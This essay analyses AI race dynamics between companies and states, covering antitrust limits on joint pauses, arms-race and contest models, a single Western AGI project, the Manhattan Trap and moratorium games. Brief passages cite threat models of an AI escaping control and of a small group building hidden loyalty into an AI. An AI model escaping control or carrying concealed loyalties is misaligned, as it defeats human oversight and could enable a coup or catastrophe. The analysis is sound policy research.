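Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree on how much they will sell. A joint pause in releasing or developing AI looks like such an agreement. Felstead also sees risks in sharing sensitive information, dividing up markets and any arrangement that affects prices. The possibility of a court case may deter companies from making a safety agreement, even if a court would eventually approve it. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

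The conflict is substantive and not just a result of unclear wording. The formula 1 − 1/n is a standard way of explaining why cartels are harder to sustain when there are more firms. Competition authorities value large numbers because they make it harder for firms to hold back together on price, and the same difficulty can obstruct an agreement on safety precautions.

One answer is a narrow antitrust exemption. Felstead suggests building on existing American laws that protect joint research and some information sharing. Until 2024, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission also had joint guidelines that recognised benefits from cooperation between competitors. Anthropic has asked for guidance on safety cooperation in particular. An exemption for sharing test results and incident reports would be easier to confine to safety than one for agreeing to limit output, but it would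 do less to slow the race.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When one model fails, its developer and the others would pause related work until they have adequate precautions. In one version, a single auditor tests everyone's models, so developers don't have to judge one another. Alaga and Schuett still name competition law as a major obstacle.

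Adding developers to this scheme causes a different problem by making pauses more frequent. If each developer has a 10 percent chance of failing a test in a given quarter, independently of the others, two developers would trigger a pause in 19 percent of quarters and ten in 65 percent. Careful companies would then have to stop repeatedly because of other developers' failures, and they might leave the scheme. Limiting each pause to work that shares the same danger would reduce this problem.

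If a law binds every developer, no company has to persuade eight others to join an agreement. In November Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He also wanted a delay of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. An American law would not bind foreign developers, however.

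### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "regulatory capture", or using fear to shape rules in its own favour. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports the accusation but concludes that the company's leaders sincerely believe their warnings. When Amodei proposed pacing a year later, Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic's November delay partly met this challenge, since no law required it, but it was short and hard to verify.

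The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge for another reason. According to UA.News, he argues that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, while the AI debate is public and most people are wary of the industry. That makes a secret bargain less likely, but public rules can still favour large companies, and people can sincerely support rules that benefit them.

The effect on newcomers depends on how a law slows development. Suppose evaluators and audits cost every developer 10 units a year. That is 1 percent of a budget of 1,000 but 20 percent of a budget of 50, so the requirement would burden small developers most. A limit on the most capable models would at first help newcomers, because a newcomer below the limit, like the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model, could keep advancing while the leaders waited. Amodei's proposals include both kinds of rule. A law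 could reduce the burden by requiring audits only for developers near the frontier. But if it still drove some developers out, the rest would find it easier to agree on prices as well as on safety.

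## Companies that race inside states that race

The five American and four Chinese companies at the frontier have rivals both at home and abroad. This is nested competition, in which companies compete inside states that are themselves rivals. A national law can slow every company in one country while leaving foreign ones free to continue, and measures that ease competition at home can worsen the race between states.

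### Two kinds of reaction in one race

Suppose two states have m identical companies each. A company raises its effort by k1 for every unit of a home rival's effort and by k2 for every unit of a foreign rival's. It has m − 1 rivals at home and m abroad. If all the companies make the same effort x, Richardson's equation becomes:

dx/dt = ((m − 1)k1 + m × k2)x − ax + g

The race is stable only if (m − 1)k1 + m × k2 is below a. The table uses k1 = 0.2, k2 = 0.1 and a = 1.

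| Companies per state | Reaction to home rivals | Reaction to foreign rivals | Total | Where each company settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1g |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.7g |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.3g |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | never |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | runaway |

With five companies in each state, neither the domestic nor the foreign rivalry would run away by itself. Companies that ignored foreign rivals would settle at 5g, and companies that ignored domestic rivals would settle at 2g. The race runs away only because companies respond to both, so someone who studied only American competition could wrongly conclude that the race is stable.

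The two states need not have the same number of companies. If one state has five companies, the race settles when the other has one or two, but runs away when the other has three or more.

Merging a state's companies into a single project removes k1, their reaction to one another, but not their reaction to foreign effort. If five companies each respond by 0.1 to a unit of foreign effort, they respond by 0.5 in total, and a merged project that took over their budgets would do the same. If both states merged their companies, the total would fall from 1.3 to 0.5, and the race would settle.

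Merged projects might react more strongly than that, because each government could see the other's project as a threat to its security. Merging five companies on each side into one project slows the race if the new coefficient is below 1.3, but stops the runaway only if it is below 1. With three companies on each side, the total coefficient was only 0.7 before the merger, so a merged coefficient of 0.8 would raise total effort by half, and one above 1 would turn a stable race into a runaway.

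A merger in only one state achieves less. If one state merges its five companies and the other keeps five, the race still runs away unless the merged project's reaction to foreign effort is below 0.4. If the other state has four companies, the race settles even when that reaction is 0.5.

Nobody has measured k1 or k2. Companies in the same country compete for many of the same staff, chips and customers, which is a reason to expect k1 to be larger. Fears about national security could make k2 larger.

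### Contests within contests

Contest theory gives a reason to expect less total effort when companies compete inside rival states. In Tullock's contest, four equal companies competing for a prize worth V spend 0.75V in total. Suppose instead that two states have two companies each, and the states compete first. Each state's chance of winning is its companies' share of total spending in that round. The winning state's two companies then compete for the prize.

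In the second round, the two companies spend 0.25V each, and each can expect a net gain of 0.25V. A company therefore values its state's victory in the first round at only 0.25V, and would rather its compatriot did the spending. All four companies together spend 0.125V in the first round. With the 0.5V spent in the second, the total is 0.625V, a sixth less than if all four had competed directly.

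| Companies per state | All compete directly | States first, then companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5V | 0.5V |
| 2 | 0.75V | 0.625V |
| 3 | 0.83V | 0.72V |
| 5 | 0.9V | 0.82V |

Wärneryd, in *Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization*, finds that people who fight over shares of national income also waste less in total under a federal system than under a single central government.

Münster (2004), in *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*, shows that this saving depends on the order of the rounds. When the contest between groups comes first, participants spend less on it because they know that winning will start another costly fight within their own group. If both contests happen at once, the four companies spend 0.75V again. AI companies compete at home and abroad at the same time, so the simultaneous version fits them better.

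In Münster's version, dividing companies between states can even raise total spending. Suppose the contest at home is half as decisive as the contest between states, so extra spending does less to win it. Four companies would then spend 0.375V in total if all were in one country, but 0.5V if split between two rival states.

He also models participants who divide a fixed budget among fighting members of their own group, fighting the other group and productive work. In a simple case with two companies in each of two states, each company puts half its budget into rivalry at home, a quarter into rivalry abroad and a quarter into productive work. If the contest between the states becomes twice as decisive, rivalry abroad rises to 40 percent of the budget, drawing resources from both rivalry at home, which falls to 40 percent, and productive work, which falls to 20 percent.

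Even when the states compete first, the saving requires that companies pay for that round and care only about their own profits. If Z is the value that whoever pays for the first round places on a national victory, total spending is:

0.5V + Z/2

For a company acting alone, Z is 0.25V. If a government paid the costs and counted the gains of both its companies, Z would be 0.5V, which would bring the total back to 0.75V. If the government also valued victory at V for national security, Z would be 1.5V and the total would be 1.25V, more than the commercial prize is worth.

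Mergers shift spending towards the contest between states. If both states merge their two companies, total spending falls from 0.625V to 0.5V, but spending on the contest between states rises from 0.125V to 0.5V because neither merged company would have to share the prize. If only one state merges its companies, its spending against the other rises from 0.06V to 0.16V, it wins four times out of five, and total spending falls to 0.3V. *Group competition for rents* (Katz and Tokatlidu, 1996) likewise found that such contests waste less when the groups differ in size.

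### Foreign rivalry as an argument against regulation

Companies can cite foreign rivals when a government proposes to regulate them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg as stressing, in August 2026, the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The paper reports that the Trump administration also opposes regulation, arguing that the United States could fall behind competitors.

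The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made the same argument against a public statement of October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the institute's reply that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute also pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

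Some researchers think American companies exaggerate the threat from China. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which knows more about AI than the officials it lobbies and gains from lighter rules. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry to earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats, though they think some of the people telling this story believe it.

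Even if China isn't racing to superintelligence, it could still benefit from American rules. Chinese companies already compete for American customers, and a rule that delayed only American models would help them. The argument is weaker against rules that cause little delay, such as a duty to report incidents. It is also weaker if Chinese companies mostly follow American companies and would slow down with them.

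In the two-level model, a successful appeal to foreign rivalry can make the race less stable in two ways. Lighter regulation lowers a, the restraint on each company's effort, and greater fear of foreign rivals raises k2. With three companies in each state, the reactions total 0.7, so the race no longer settles if deregulation cuts a from 1 to 0.7. It also fails to settle if a stays at 1 but k2 doubles to 0.2.

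The American government relies on company rivalry for speed. The Trump administration leaves building frontier models to private companies and has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" for those companies. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reports that when Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump responded, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Later that month he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

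Companies can therefore justify racing by saying that their government wants them to win, and the government can justify not restraining them by saying that they would otherwise lose. Open Magazine notes that companies know the most about their own systems but profit from weak rules, while governments can demand accountability but want national leadership in AI.

The US government doesn't always put the race first, however. It has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, and it allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues infer from this that the United States has not consistently tried to win a race. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel forced to start if Americans keep insisting that it already has.

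### The case for one Western project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI before anyone else. Such a programme could merge the American AI companies or replace them.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines how combining Western AGI efforts into a single project would affect racing. A single project would have no Western competitor to race against, though its internal teams might still compete. The gain would be smaller if government rules could already control racing among separate companies, or if those companies were competing to look safer, for instance by publishing safety research or testing one another's models.

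A merger's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A merged project could pool the companies' computing power and extend the American lead, which would give the project more time to be careful. But China might merge its companies in response.

The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough estimate of these effects. They put each doubling of computing power at a little over three months. If five equal American companies merged, the new project would have five times the computing power of each, worth about seven and a half months. If China then merged four equal companies, it would gain about six and a half. The net American gain would be about one month, before counting any delay from bureaucracy or lost innovation.

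A project whose stated purpose was to beat China might also be politically harder to stop, however large its lead became. Forethought adds that China might try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

The effect on theft is equally uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems to protect and more government help in doing so. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would also have more staff and buildings to guard.

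Forethought's best guess is that a single project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would have little reason to sell its best systems to the public and would be closely tied to the government. A small group could more easily build hidden loyalty to itself into the AI, which would raise the risk of a coup. Forethought is very unsure of this judgement, and thinks how a single project is designed matters more than whether there is one.

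Critics reply that every additional project is another chance to build an AI that escapes control, and that one such AI could be enough to cause a catastrophe. They believe attack is easier than defence, so a safe AI built a few months earlier might not help much. People who favour having several projects answer that one success could also be enough, because a company that found a reliable safety method could share it or prove to regulators that it worked.

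Suppose each project independently has a 40 percent chance of making its AI safe. With five projects, the chance of a good outcome is 92 percent if one success is enough to protect everyone, but only 1 percent if all five must succeed. Which condition applies may change over time. While AI systems are too weak to cause a global disaster, the world can survive failures, and more attempts at safety are valuable. Extra projects become much more dangerous once a single failure could be fatal.

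The critics also argue that regulation strict enough to control five projects would amount to centralisation. But a regulator could decide who may train the most powerful models without owning them, and the companies would remain separate centres of power. An intermediate option is for one public project to train and test the base models while several companies adapt them and compete to sell the results. That would end the race to train the largest model but keep some competition for customers. A government could later abandon this arrangement, whereas separate companies would have their own reasons to resist a takeover.

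### How a national project could provoke its rival

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for a national project to build superintelligence is self-defeating. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres before it finished.

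An American project could avoid that danger if its rivals didn't realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no need to race them. It could also try to stay secret, although power use, chip orders and the movement of researchers would probably give it away. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be very close, leaving no time for the precautions a lead is supposed to allow.

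Better security doesn't solve the problem, because rivals that can't keep up by stealing the project's results have more reason to attack. The strictest security would also concentrate the work in fewer places, which would make a single strike more effective.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

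With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. The number of developers affects how easily it can reach that level of confidence. If four rival companies each decided independently, the state would need to think each had about a 58 percent chance of holding back. If the rival government could stop all four with one order, an 11 percent chance that it would give the order would be enough.

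The payoffs are only an illustration. Even a state that fears disaster may race if it lacks that confidence. In another of their examples, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will develop it if the United States doesn't, and considers that outcome just as bad, so going ahead is the lesser risk.

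Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

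A private company close to superintelligence would threaten a rival state about as much as a national project would, so avoiding a national project doesn't remove the danger. A national project would mainly give rivals an earlier and clearer signal, because once a government announces a race to superintelligence, it is harder for them to hope it has other aims.

### When two states would choose to stop

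In a May 2026 paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues tested whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A winner that paused has safe AI, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states. Pausing slows a state down but leaves it some chance of winning later.

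In the model, each state values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm to each state from loss of control, and σ is the uncertainty about how to reach superintelligence. When σ is low, a small advantage in capability or speed is usually enough to win. The table shows the values of C, calculated from the paper's formulas, above which two equally capable states would pause.

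| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pauses if the rival also pauses | Pauses whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if loss of control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, as in *The Manhattan Trap*. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races, because its own racing would add too much to the danger.

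A large gap between the states makes a joint pause harder to keep. If the leader's advantage is twice what a state gains in speed by racing, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the leader pauses at any positive C, since it will probably win anyway. But the other state races unless C is above 3.9, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. A large American lead might therefore make the United States more careful and China less careful.

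The paper models only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more would make a moratorium harder to sustain. Their formula confirms this for nine equal developers that decide for themselves, with W and σ as in the first row. A developer that races while the other eight pause more than triples its chance of winning, from 11 to 36 percent. The nine can sustain a joint pause only if C is above 3.6. If C is between 1.6 and 3.6, two governments could keep to a moratorium that their nine companies would break. This assumes that companies fear a disaster as much as governments do, and that governments can enforce what they agree.

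Nobody knows how high C is for governments. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising, citing a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. These show concern, but not that any government considers losing control of AI much worse than losing to a rival. Trump's statements in September 2026 suggest that his administration worries more about losing to China.

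The model also treats each state as a single rational actor. A president who faces an election within four years may value a quick victory more than the country's long-term interests warrant, and lobbying by companies can lead the government to underestimate the risk.

### What governments have agreed so far

States have imposed some limits that competing companies had not agreed on among themselves. The licensing system that the White House set up after Claude Mythos applies to American companies whatever their rivals do. In China, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable humanlike custom agents before new rules took effect in July 2026 (South China Morning Post, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, 2026). Neither company had to worry that the other would keep its agents and take its users. Both limits address particular dangers or products and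 do not control how fast the frontier advances.

All five American frontier developers and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Audits could reduce safety erosion if companies take them seriously, but would not stop runaway escalation.

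A government can also help companies coordinate in ways they can't easily manage on their own. Under the accord, a company that signs can see that its main American rivals have signed too, and the president's involvement gives each company a political reason not to be the one that refuses. However, the accord covers no Chinese developer, so it could affect k1 but not k2.

The United States and China began to address their own rivalry in the same week. After Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel could prevent one state from mistaking an accident for an attack,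 and regular talks could help each judge the other's progress more accurately, but neither limits how much either country builds.

Limits on frontier development would require each state to check that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this, because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI and would need large, visible facilities. The difference is less clear when companies train frontier models for customers in the same data centres that a government would use for a secret project. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Most were far from the frontier, but if cheaper methods brought a few of them close, an agreement between Washington and Beijing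 would no longer cover every developer who could undermine it.
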